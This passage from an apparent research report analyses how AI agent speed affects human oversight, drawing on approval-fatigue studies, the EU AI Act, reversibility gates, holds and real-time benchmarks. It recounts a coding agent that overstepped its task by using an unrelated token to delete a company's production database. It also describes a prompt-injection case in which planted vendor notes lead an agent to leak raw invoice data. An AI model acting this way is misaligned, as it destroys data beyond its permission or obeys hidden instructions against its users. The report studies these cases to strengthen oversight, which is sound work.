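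Figures from real use point the same way, though less clearly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some of what they are asked to judge, though they may be rejecting an approach they dislike rather than a danger they see. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

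### Habit, and what speed adds to it

Testers in Anthropic's experiment had no time limit for answering prompts, yet they approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands. The study is therefore evidence of habituation, often called approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving harmless requests stop reading them. It doesn't establish that people lack time to judge what a fast agent does. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so slowing the agent down would probably not have helped.

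Speed could still make the habit worse. In the example with waiting, the slow agent's reviewer reaches the 50th prompt after about 108 minutes, and the fast agent's reviewer after about 33. If fatigue depends on the number of prompts, the fast agent tires its reviewer in less than a third of the time. If people also recover during the longer gaps, the difference is larger. Anthropic didn't vary the agent's pace, so the experiment doesn't show whether speed has this effect.

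A faster agent also makes waiting more annoying. The 30-second review adds 30% to the slow agent's time for ten steps and 300% to the fast agent's. Many Claude Code users already avoid such waits. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

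This is a choice, though, and a faster agent leaves more time for review. The fast agent finishes ten steps in 40 seconds, including a full 30-second review, while the slow agent needs 100 seconds with no review. Even with a 90-second review, the fast agent would take no longer than the slow one. But so far, many users seem to prefer not to wait.

### An overseer who gets worse at the job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They see a deeper problem than reviewer fatigue, which is that using an agent erodes the attention, judgement and task knowledge people need to supervise it.

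On this view, an agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than its user, who is usually trying to get work done at the same time, can meaningfully review them. Reviewers therefore take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, or treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Because an agent can depart from its plan after a user has carefully reviewed it, the fact that users reject 39% of plans is only limited reassurance.

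Oversight also weakens more slowly as people who hand over their work get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to notice a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next reviewer less likely to look closely.

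The evidence for these steps is uneven. A large experiment now supports the claim about approval fatigue. The paper's evidence for the loss of skill comes from research into other kinds of automation, developers' own reports and early studies of chatbots. One of those studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Most of the argument would also apply to a slow agent if people used it enough.

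One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. Anthropic's testers adapted in the wrong direction within a single session, but a few hours can't show what a professional reviewer would learn over a year, particularly after being caught in a few mistakes.

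Several of the paper's remedies would reduce the reviewer load or spread it out. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, automated checks can handle whatever needs no judgement, and organisations can rotate reviewers and enforce breaks. Organisations can also test whether reviewers are still reading by planting known errors in an agent's output and seeing whether they catch them, which is roughly what Anthropic did with its testers.

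Reviewing an agent's actions as a batch after it has finished lets people judge them better, but in open environments this only helps if the actions can be reversed.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Aquino (2026) confirms the date in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. At first sight, the deletion is the kind of accident that opponents of fast agents have in mind.

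PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing, it hit a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deleting production data.

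The agent then sent Railway a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. "It took 9 seconds," Crane wrote. The volume's backups were stored in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

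Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote that account, though some later summaries, such as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, leave this out. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway's account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) agrees that the customer has "all their data". Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and the ordinary backups were still available, although the deletion had made them look unavailable. The harm was a few days of disruption and a lot of emergency work.

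A slower model probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Crane doesn't say how much of the nine seconds the model took and how much Railway's servers took, but even if the model took all of them, running it at a tenth of the speed would have meant only 90 seconds. The extra time would have helped only if someone had been watching and had recognised the command as a mistake, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone was watching. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but the model's speed had stopped mattering once Railway received the command.

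Someone watching live might have noticed the agent searching for a token in files unrelated to its task. The search would have been easier to spot if the agent had been slower, which is the best argument that speed mattered.

Crane also stresses that PocketOS was using the flagship model and not Cursor's "small/fast variant", so nobody had chosen a weaker model to gain speed. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. This is weak evidence that more thinking would have prevented the deletion, because a model's explanation after the fact may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Even if more thinking would have helped, an operator can ask for it without making the model generate text more slowly.

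When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company held the deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it. Commands sent directly by software skipped the hold. Another customer had lost a volume that way on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that there was no grace period. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the hold to such commands so that, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) puts it, an overeager agent can't wipe out data "in a single round-trip".

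Stretching nine seconds to forty-eight hours would require slowing a model down by a factor of 19,200. No operator would do that, and a hold on deletions would make it unnecessary.

### What European law requires

Under the current text of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This duty doesn't apply yet. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Finally, they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

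High-risk systems were originally due to meet these requirements from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to assess compliance were running late. An annotated copy of *Article 14* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

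Article 14 sets no time limit for intervening and no maximum pace for the system. A provider could install a stop button on an agent that finishes its work before anyone can press it. A regulator could object that nobody can "effectively" oversee such an agent, and that the article requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy. On that reading, a provider that speeds up a high-risk agent might also have to add pauses, automatic checks or a way to reverse its actions. A coding agent doing routine work for a car rental platform probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the article probably wouldn't have covered the PocketOS agent even if it had been in force.

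## The case for fast agents with deliberate delays at irreversible actions

Most of what an agent does, such as reading pages, searching files and editing drafts, is harmless or easy to undo. On the third view, the agent's average speed matters little for safety as long as the operator makes it wait before the few actions nobody can reverse. It can do the rest as fast as the hardware allows.

This view comes mostly from people who design the systems around agents, such as permissions, payments and marketplaces. They rarely mention inference speed, so applying their proposals to it requires some interpretation. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) want stricter controls on making a trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider than on drafting an email. They write that the response to a failure "is ultimately governed by the task's reversibility". A system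 could automatically reassign a failed task if it was reversible, but should stop or call a person if it was critical and irreversible. Short, predictable, low-stakes tasks could skip most of the controls.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at set points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose "explicit verification before the agent proceeds down a consequential path". Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, want online services to offer standard ways of "voiding or undoing an agent's actions".

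### What selective delay costs

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions of one second each, and some of them have to wait 60 seconds.

| Share of actions held | Actions held | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 s (17 minutes) |
| 1% | 10 | 1,600 s (27 minutes) |
| 22% | 220 | 14,200 s (4 hours) |
| All | 1,000 | 61,000 s (17 hours) |

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions at one second each, and ten of them are irreversible. Delaying only those ten by a minute each adds 600 seconds and gives a supervisor a minute to review each one. Running the whole agent at a tenth of its speed would add 9,000 seconds and give the supervisor only ten seconds per action, with most of that time spent on reversible actions.

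The 1% row is realistic for some work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents mostly edit files, and Claude had to classify each call in isolation.

The 22% row comes from *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which applied an approval rule to recordings of agents doing simulated office and customer-service tasks. In the harmless runs, the rule would have stopped 1,904 of 8,761 actions. The rule was cautious enough to stop actions an operator could partly repair, and customer-service agents frequently change orders and bookings. Selective delay therefore slows a coding agent only a little but may slow a booking agent considerably.

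The agent can keep working during a hold if none of its remaining actions depend on the ten that are waiting. The whole job then takes at most 1,060 seconds.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

In classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and rejects actions that score below a threshold.

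Waghmare and Sufi use five classes instead. When an agent proposes an action, a classifier looks up the tool, checks the details of the request against a list of rules and returns a class. A gate then lets the action through or sends it to a person for approval.

- **R0** covers actions that only read.
- **R1** covers changes that the operator can undo exactly.
- **R2** covers changes that the operator can repair with a small, acceptable difference. For example, deleting a newly created database table may leave an empty internal table behind.
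- **R3** includes destructive changes inside a closed system.
- **R4** includes anything sent to outsiders, and any tool the classifier doesn't recognise.

The gate normally asks a person about R2 and above.

An action can be undone exactly only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the operator can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition, because deleting it doesn't make the recipient forget what it said.

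### Holds and the right to cancel

*Right to History* (2026) describes a system that holds certain actions for a person to review. When an action matches a hold rule, the system works out its cost, reserves the resources, records the request in a permanent log and notifies the agent that the action is waiting. The agent can continue with other actions in the meantime. A person then approves or rejects the request, and if nobody answers before the deadline, the system rejects it.

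Under the opposite default, the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example on a blockchain, a shared ledger that records transactions in batches called blocks. An agent submits a $50,000 trade that can't execute for 64 blocks. The agent's owner suspects tampering and revokes its trading rights 5 blocks later. The revocation needs about 20 blocks to become final, so it takes effect around block 25 and the trade fails. If the owner had waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final around block 70, and the trade could have gone through first.

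A hold of this kind only works if it is long enough:

hold > time to notice + time to decide + time for the cancellation to take effect

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to decide, depending on how much information they saw. A 60-second hold is thus long enough for a reviewer who is already watching, but not for one who is away. If the action proceeds when nobody responds, a short hold on an unattended agent delays the action without adding any review.

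The software also has to enforce the delay. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that when an agent started several actions in parallel, approval pauses in several widely used agent frameworks stopped one action but let others go ahead. The paper's remedy, a separate gate that every action has to pass through, added about a millisecond to each change. The flaw rarely showed in ordinary benchmark tasks because agents made their changes one at a time.

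### Soft deletion and other ways to undo

Soft deletion puts the delay after the command, so the agent doesn't wait. The service hides the data and schedules its erasure for later, and the owner can restore everything until then. Railway's 48-hour window is an example.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes a more general version, in which the system saves a copy of whatever the agent is about to overwrite, delete or reconfigure. Restoring a copy can't undo effects outside the system, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

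Restoring a copy can itself cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file also erased edits someone else made after the agent. A merging program kept both sets of changes if they were in different paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. The more other people and agents build on a mistake, the harder it is to undo, so a long undo window is less useful in a busy environment than it sounds.

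Payments can have an undo window too. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes keeping a buyer's money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the seller delivers. The seller has to stop issuing goods well before the escrow expires. For example, if the escrow expires at noon and collecting the money can take ten minutes, the seller must issue any ticket before 11:50. If the payment network stalls for more than ten minutes, the seller may lose both the ticket and the money.

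Chan and colleagues add that easy undoing may make developers and users careless, since they have less reason to prevent mistakes that someone else will clean up. They suggest insurance with premiums or deductibles, so that users still bear part of the cost. They also point out that nobody can undo an injury caused by a robot.

### Spending and rate limits

A rate limit restricts how often an agent may act on the outside world, however fast its model runs. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which took 42 more actions before its supervisor could stop it, was emailing customers. With a limit of five emails a minute, it would have sent ten emails instead of 42. Spending limits work the same way. If an agent may spend $200 an hour and its owner checks every three hours, the owner can lose at most $600 between checks.

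Researchers have proposed such limits for whole markets of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a tiny tax on each interaction, because agents that can act almost for free may flood a market with requests. It also proposes circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically halt activity when a measured quantity moves too far. The response would begin with higher fees or rate limits for "specific high-velocity agents" and could end with a pause of all non-essential activity. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers giving agents their own currency, which they could exchange for "a certain real-world action budget".

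Such limits do almost nothing about a single command that deletes a database.

### Staged release and plan approval

With staged release, the agent works on a draft, and the live system doesn't change until someone publishes the draft. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's staged changes collect an agent's or person's edits to a project so that the user can review them together. A hundred edits then require one decision, and the user can undo any of them before making it.

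With plan approval, the user decides before the work starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a design in which the user makes one decision about an abstract plan, and Devin, a coding agent that pauses for approval of its plan and again when it submits the finished code. In the user study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants could also add, delete, rewrite or split the steps before the agent ran them.

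A plan review might add only three minutes to the 1,000-action job. People also seem to take plans more seriously, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than single commands. But an agent can depart from an approved plan or discover midway that it doesn't work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore combines a plan preview with confirmation of any step that is "irreversible, ambiguous, or outside ordinary scope".

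### How much of this researchers have measured

| Device | Evidence on AI agents |
|---|---|
| Sorting by reversibility | Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, without live agents |
| Hold until a person approves | Khan tested enforcement, and Hossain and colleagues tested reviewers |
| Hold that expires into action | A worked example |
| Soft deletion | In use at Railway, with no measurement of harm prevented |
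| Spending and rate limits | Proposals for agent markets |
| Staged release | In use at Railway, also without measurements |
| Plan approval | In use in coding agents, with at least one user study |

Few research systems can undo an agent's actions either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back a mistake. Even fewer could reverse an effect on the outside world.

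*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial of asking users for approval less often, and its result was discouraging. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve or block each action. Another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the first group.

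A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, so the automatic "allow" rules weren't the main reason. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. This suggests that selective prompts need to be more than rare to work, though the two groups' systems differed in several ways. Eleven prompts in one sitting are also still a lot, and a single prompt a day might get more attention. A waiting period, which Yan didn't impose, might have made people think longer.

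### When nobody knows what is reversible

This approach assumes someone can tell in advance which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a higher class, often because of disagreement about whether outsiders might notice a change or who could reverse it. Tool makers' own labels are no more settled, and implied a different class from the draft for 118 of 481 tools.

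Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances. The draft listed saving a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, as exactly reversible, but the researchers then found that the documented undo command didn't restore everything if a merge was in progress.

Supporters can reply that anything doubtful should wait, because holding a reversible action wastes a minute, while releasing an irreversible one may destroy a company's data. This is sound for a single action, but holding every call to a doubtful tool moves the agent from the 1% row of the cost table towards the 22% row.

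Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across several. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

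The researchers built a monitor that tracks which files derive from which, and showed its findings to reviewers. With an ordinary prompt, reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests. They approved 24% when the screen also stated the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and it was uncertain whether organising it better helped further. With one agent, letting the monitor block actions by itself reduced the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43% to 5%.

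Waghmare and Sufi's gate takes a simpler approach to the same problem. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every message to an unapproved destination as irreversible. It would have stopped all 29 recorded attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval before every change. It needed only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. So a gate that tracks earlier steps can catch some cumulative harm with few extra approvals, though these were recordings and nobody knows what the agents would have tried next.

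### Pressure to remove the delays

*Distributional AGI Safety* warns that if safety checks add cost and delay, "safer agents may end up at a competitive disadvantage". Faster inference increases that disadvantage. If 1% of actions trigger a 60-second hold, an agent that takes ten seconds per action would save less than 6% of its time by skipping the holds. At a tenth of a second per action, skipping them would cut a 1,000-action job from 700 seconds to 100.

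Some users drop checks even without pressure from competitors. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. Interrupting works well for a bad edit, which the user can undo, but it comes too late once the agent has sent an email.

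One answer is to put the delay in the service that receives the command. Railway's 48-hour window applies to everyone's agents, so no operator gains an advantage by running an agent without it. A customer could still move to a host with no such window, but has little reason to, because soft deletion doesn't slow the agent down. It is harder to get businesses to adopt holds on payments and orders. Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist reversible orders because these make demand harder to predict. They suggest that governments could intervene, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card charges.

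### Facts change during a hold

A deliberate delay lengthens the TOCTOU window, the time between checking a fact and acting on it. If relevant facts change once a minute on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of a change during a 60-second delay is 63%, compared with 1.3% for a fast agent that acts at once. The delay therefore protects against the agent's mistakes but increases the risk of acting on outdated information, which fast inference had reduced.

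The system therefore has to check the facts again when the hold ends, using the pre-execution validation described earlier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "defer" step, which releases an action only once a stated condition is true and reconsiders it if the deadline passes first. Hossain and colleagues require a new check if an action's details change after a person has reviewed it. Khan's gate guarantees that a rejected action never happens, but doesn't check whether an approved one still makes sense.

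How often a delay blocks an action depends on which changes cancel it. If any change does, an agent facing one change a minute would need almost three 60-second holds on average to complete one action. A condition such as "buy if the ticket still costs $600 or less" would ignore most changes and cancel the purchase only for those the user cares about.

Some irreversible actions are also urgent, such as selling shares while the price is falling. A minute's delay might cost more than the mistake it was meant to prevent. An operator can limit the amount at stake in advance, but still has to choose between acting quickly and leaving time for someone to object.

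## Does acting sooner mean deciding worse? Driving, robots and timed tasks

Some decisions can't be delayed. A car has to brake before it reaches the pedestrian, and a robot has to catch a falling cup before it lands. In such tasks, a fast agent may act before reasoning through the decision, which is part of what Raghavan and Schneier mean when they say an agent can't be fast, smart and secure all at once.

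Suppose an agent has ten seconds to respond to an offer. It can respond early or use the whole ten seconds to think:

| Tokens per second | Tokens of thought | Acts after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 10 s |
| 60 | 48 | 0.8 s |
| 750 | 600 | 0.8 s |
| 750 | 3,000 | 4 s |
| 750 | 7,500 | 10 s |

A model that generates 60 tokens per second can write only about two short sentences of reasoning if it must act within 0.8 seconds. The faster model can write the full 600 tokens in that time, or 7,500 if it keeps reasoning until the deadline. Faster inference therefore lets an agent act sooner without reasoning less.

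However fast its inference, an agent that acts after 0.8 seconds also misses whatever it would have learned by waiting the other 9.2 seconds.

### The same agent in a slower world

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small video games that keep moving while the agent thinks. In one, the agent has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys drift and rotate. The researchers can slow a game's clock without changing the agent. Slowing the game by a factor of 16 is equivalent to running the whole agent 16 times faster, so changing the clock is close to a direct test of speed.

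GPT-6 Astra, at a high reasoning effort, passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. When the game paused until the agent acted, it passed 75%. Ultrafast mode runs Astra up to 8 times faster than Standard, so its pass rate at normal game speed might be between 17% and 48%.

Extra thinking also helped more when there was more time. High effort beat low effort by one point at normal speed and by 15 points at a sixty-fourth of that speed.

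These figures measure games won, not harm avoided. The games are also hard, and one author, who hadn't seen them before, won 9 out of 20. Speed does little to help a model that can't solve the task anyway. Qwen3.8-27B passed only 2% of the games even after the researchers rewrote them to remove the need for real-time reactions.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates different generation speeds by advancing the clock as the model writes, for example by one second for every 64 tokens. Its 50 tasks include winning a live auction and steering a moving snake. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64, and 62% when writing took no time. Kimi-K3 gained only 2 percentage points from the same doubling of speed, but reached 60% when writing took no time.

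### When more thought makes things worse

Under time pressure, thinking longer at the same speed can help or hurt. All six models that Tang and colleagues compared did better at high reasoning effort with the clock stopped. With the clock running at 64 tokens per second, high effort lowered Claude Opus 5's success from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%. In one game of Gomoku, a board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed the ten-second limit for a move because it spent 12.5 seconds and 1,501 tokens rechecking coordinates.

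Models that barely deliberate fail differently. Tang and colleagues had an AI judge sort the failed runs by cause. For three fast models with fixed reasoning effort, the judge attributed only 0.7% of failures to excessive thinking. It attributed 26% to acting when they should have waited or waiting when they should have acted, about twice the share for the other models.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, separated late answers from wrong ones. They asked models to keep a decision up to date as events streamed in, such as whether a call centre should pause its recorder because a customer is reading out card details. If the answer comes late, the recorder captures the card number, however well the model reasoned. As long as the delay is shorter than the gaps between changes, their results roughly follow this rule:

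share of time right ≈ accuracy × (1 − delay ÷ average time between changes)

Suppose the right answer changes every 10 seconds. A model that is 95% accurate and takes 2 seconds to answer is right 76% of the time. A weaker model that is 80% accurate and takes 0.2 seconds does slightly better, at 78%. Running the original model ten times faster would make it right 93% of the time. So a weaker model can be worth choosing when the better one is slow, but speeding up the better one helps much more.

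When time was ignored, GPT-6 Astra gave the right answer in 99.9% of cases. On a running clock, its current answer was right only 49.5% of the time, averaged over streams that updated at intervals from half a second to eight seconds. Jev, a "decision model" that picks from preset options without writing out its reasoning, responded in 0.23 seconds. It was right in only 62.4% of cases when time was ignored, but was still right 58.5% of the time on the running clock.

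Switching off reasoning helped one model and hurt another. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 81.9%, but it answered 0.77 seconds sooner, and the share of time it was right rose from 52.1% to 55.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 43.5%, and the share of time it was right fell from 45.5% to 30.9%.

### Thinking and acting at the same time

An agent can act before it finishes thinking. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs on three games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake and cooking with a partner. A reactive agent used DeepSeek V3 to answer within each turn. A planning agent used DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and could think across several turns. A combined agent ran both models, and the reactive one read the planner's unfinished reasoning just before each move.

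The researchers measured the length of each turn in tokens. When they cut turns from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1, while the combined agent's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. When they made the games harder instead, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 and the combined agent's from 0.88 to 0.50. Cutting R1 off when its time ran out worked worse than using V3 from the start.

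An 8,000-token turn in these games took about six minutes at the roughly 21 tokens per second that Wen and colleagues measured. At 750 tokens per second, it would take about 11 seconds, which is fast enough for some web tasks but far too slow for driving.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by running several threads of one model at once and letting each read the others' working memory. One thread can reason while another takes in new input and a third checks whether an answer is ready. Many robot controllers similarly combine a fast component that acts with a slower one that reasons, but developers usually train them to work this way. This system uses ordinary Qwen models without extra training.

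One of its tests was to watch a running computer system's logs for faults such as memory leaks. There were 34 tasks, and the researchers recorded how much of the log had arrived before the agent answered. The results for the larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, were:

| How the agent worked | Correct answers | Log seen before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything, then answered | 21 | 100% |
| Read in order, could answer early | 16 | 59% |
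| Also skipped parts that looked unimportant | 9 | 66% |
| Reasoned while the log arrived | 19 | 55% |

The asynchronous agent answered after about half the log and got only two fewer tasks right than the agent that read all of it. With 34 tasks, that difference could be due to chance or to answering before seeing all the evidence. The asynchronous agent also needed an instruction to ignore unrelated problems. Without that instruction, it fell behind the log and scored below 10%.

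The slow thinking can also happen in advance. In *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second. Sol played better than Jev in five of six games when the clock stopped while it thought, but on a running clock it scored 1.5 out of 100 to Jev's 13.5. The researchers then had Sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it. Jev's score rose to 24.2, with no help from Sol during play. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent, Astra, did something similar when they let it run code. It wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its pass rate rose from 9% to 31%.

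*Second Thought* (2026) proposes letting a model think while it waits for its tools. In the earlier example, the tools took 2 seconds per step, which is enough time to generate 1,500 tokens at 750 tokens per second.

Yakushev and colleagues warn that an agent with a quick part and a careful part may do something harmful before the slower reasoning or monitoring can intervene. Corrections that arrive late can also do harm. When Lin and Wang paired Jev with Terra on a stream that updated every second, letting Terra's answers overwrite newer ones from Jev lowered the share of time the system was right from 56.7% to 49.4%. Discarding the outdated corrections prevented this drop.

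### Fourteen metres a second

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres every second.

| Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 0.8 s | 11 m | 22 m |
| 1 s | 14 m | 28 m |
| 10 s | 139 m | 278 m |

At 50 km/h, a car controlled by an agent that thinks for ten seconds would travel 139 metres on outdated information about the road. Even if the agent took only 0.8 seconds, the car would travel more than two car lengths before braking.

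Automated cars use specialised systems that react much faster than this, and the best of them don't seem to make worse decisions as a result. The robotaxi company Waymo (2022) compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger, a much higher standard than the average driver. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's system and the driver model in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the driver model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

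This is Waymo's own research, and the difference is two simulated crashes. The comparison also doesn't isolate reaction time, because the system and the model may choose different manoeuvres. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a driver model that also chooses between braking and swerving and can anticipate danger. Anticipation can reduce the need for fast reactions, because a driver who slows down before a blind corner has more time to react to whatever is behind it.

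On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash involved both a failure of the system's judgement and a delay its designers had added. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 72 km/h. It kept tracking her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

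Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation that the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second while it sounded an alert for the human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

Uber's engineers added the delay to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. If a car brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag, the driver behind may run into it. One more second of sensor data may show that the obstacle isn't there, so the engineers were trading time for accuracy.

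But a car keeps moving while it waits. This one-second hold used up about 20 metres of road, whereas a hold on deleting a database leaves the data in place. It also relied on a person who wasn't watching, and one second is too short to get their attention and have them act.

A rough calculation suggests how much difference that second could have made. A car travelling at 18 metres per second (65 km/h) is about 22 metres from an impact that is 1.2 seconds away. If it brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it hits at about 17 km/h, or about 35 km/h if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. Both speeds are much lower than 63 km/h.

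The NTSB found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in automatic braking, and made it available again after the crash. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The system lost 4.4 seconds because it misinterpreted what it detected, and another second by design. A faster computer running the same software would probably have made the same error slightly sooner.

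### Which speed gains preserve judgement

Serving the same model faster doesn't make its decisions worse, but compressing it too far does. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested compression in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, using Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters in a simulated market that gave better prices to faster traders. They shortened response times by storing and processing the models' numbers with fewer bits.

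| Model | Response time | Simulated daily return |
|---|---|---|
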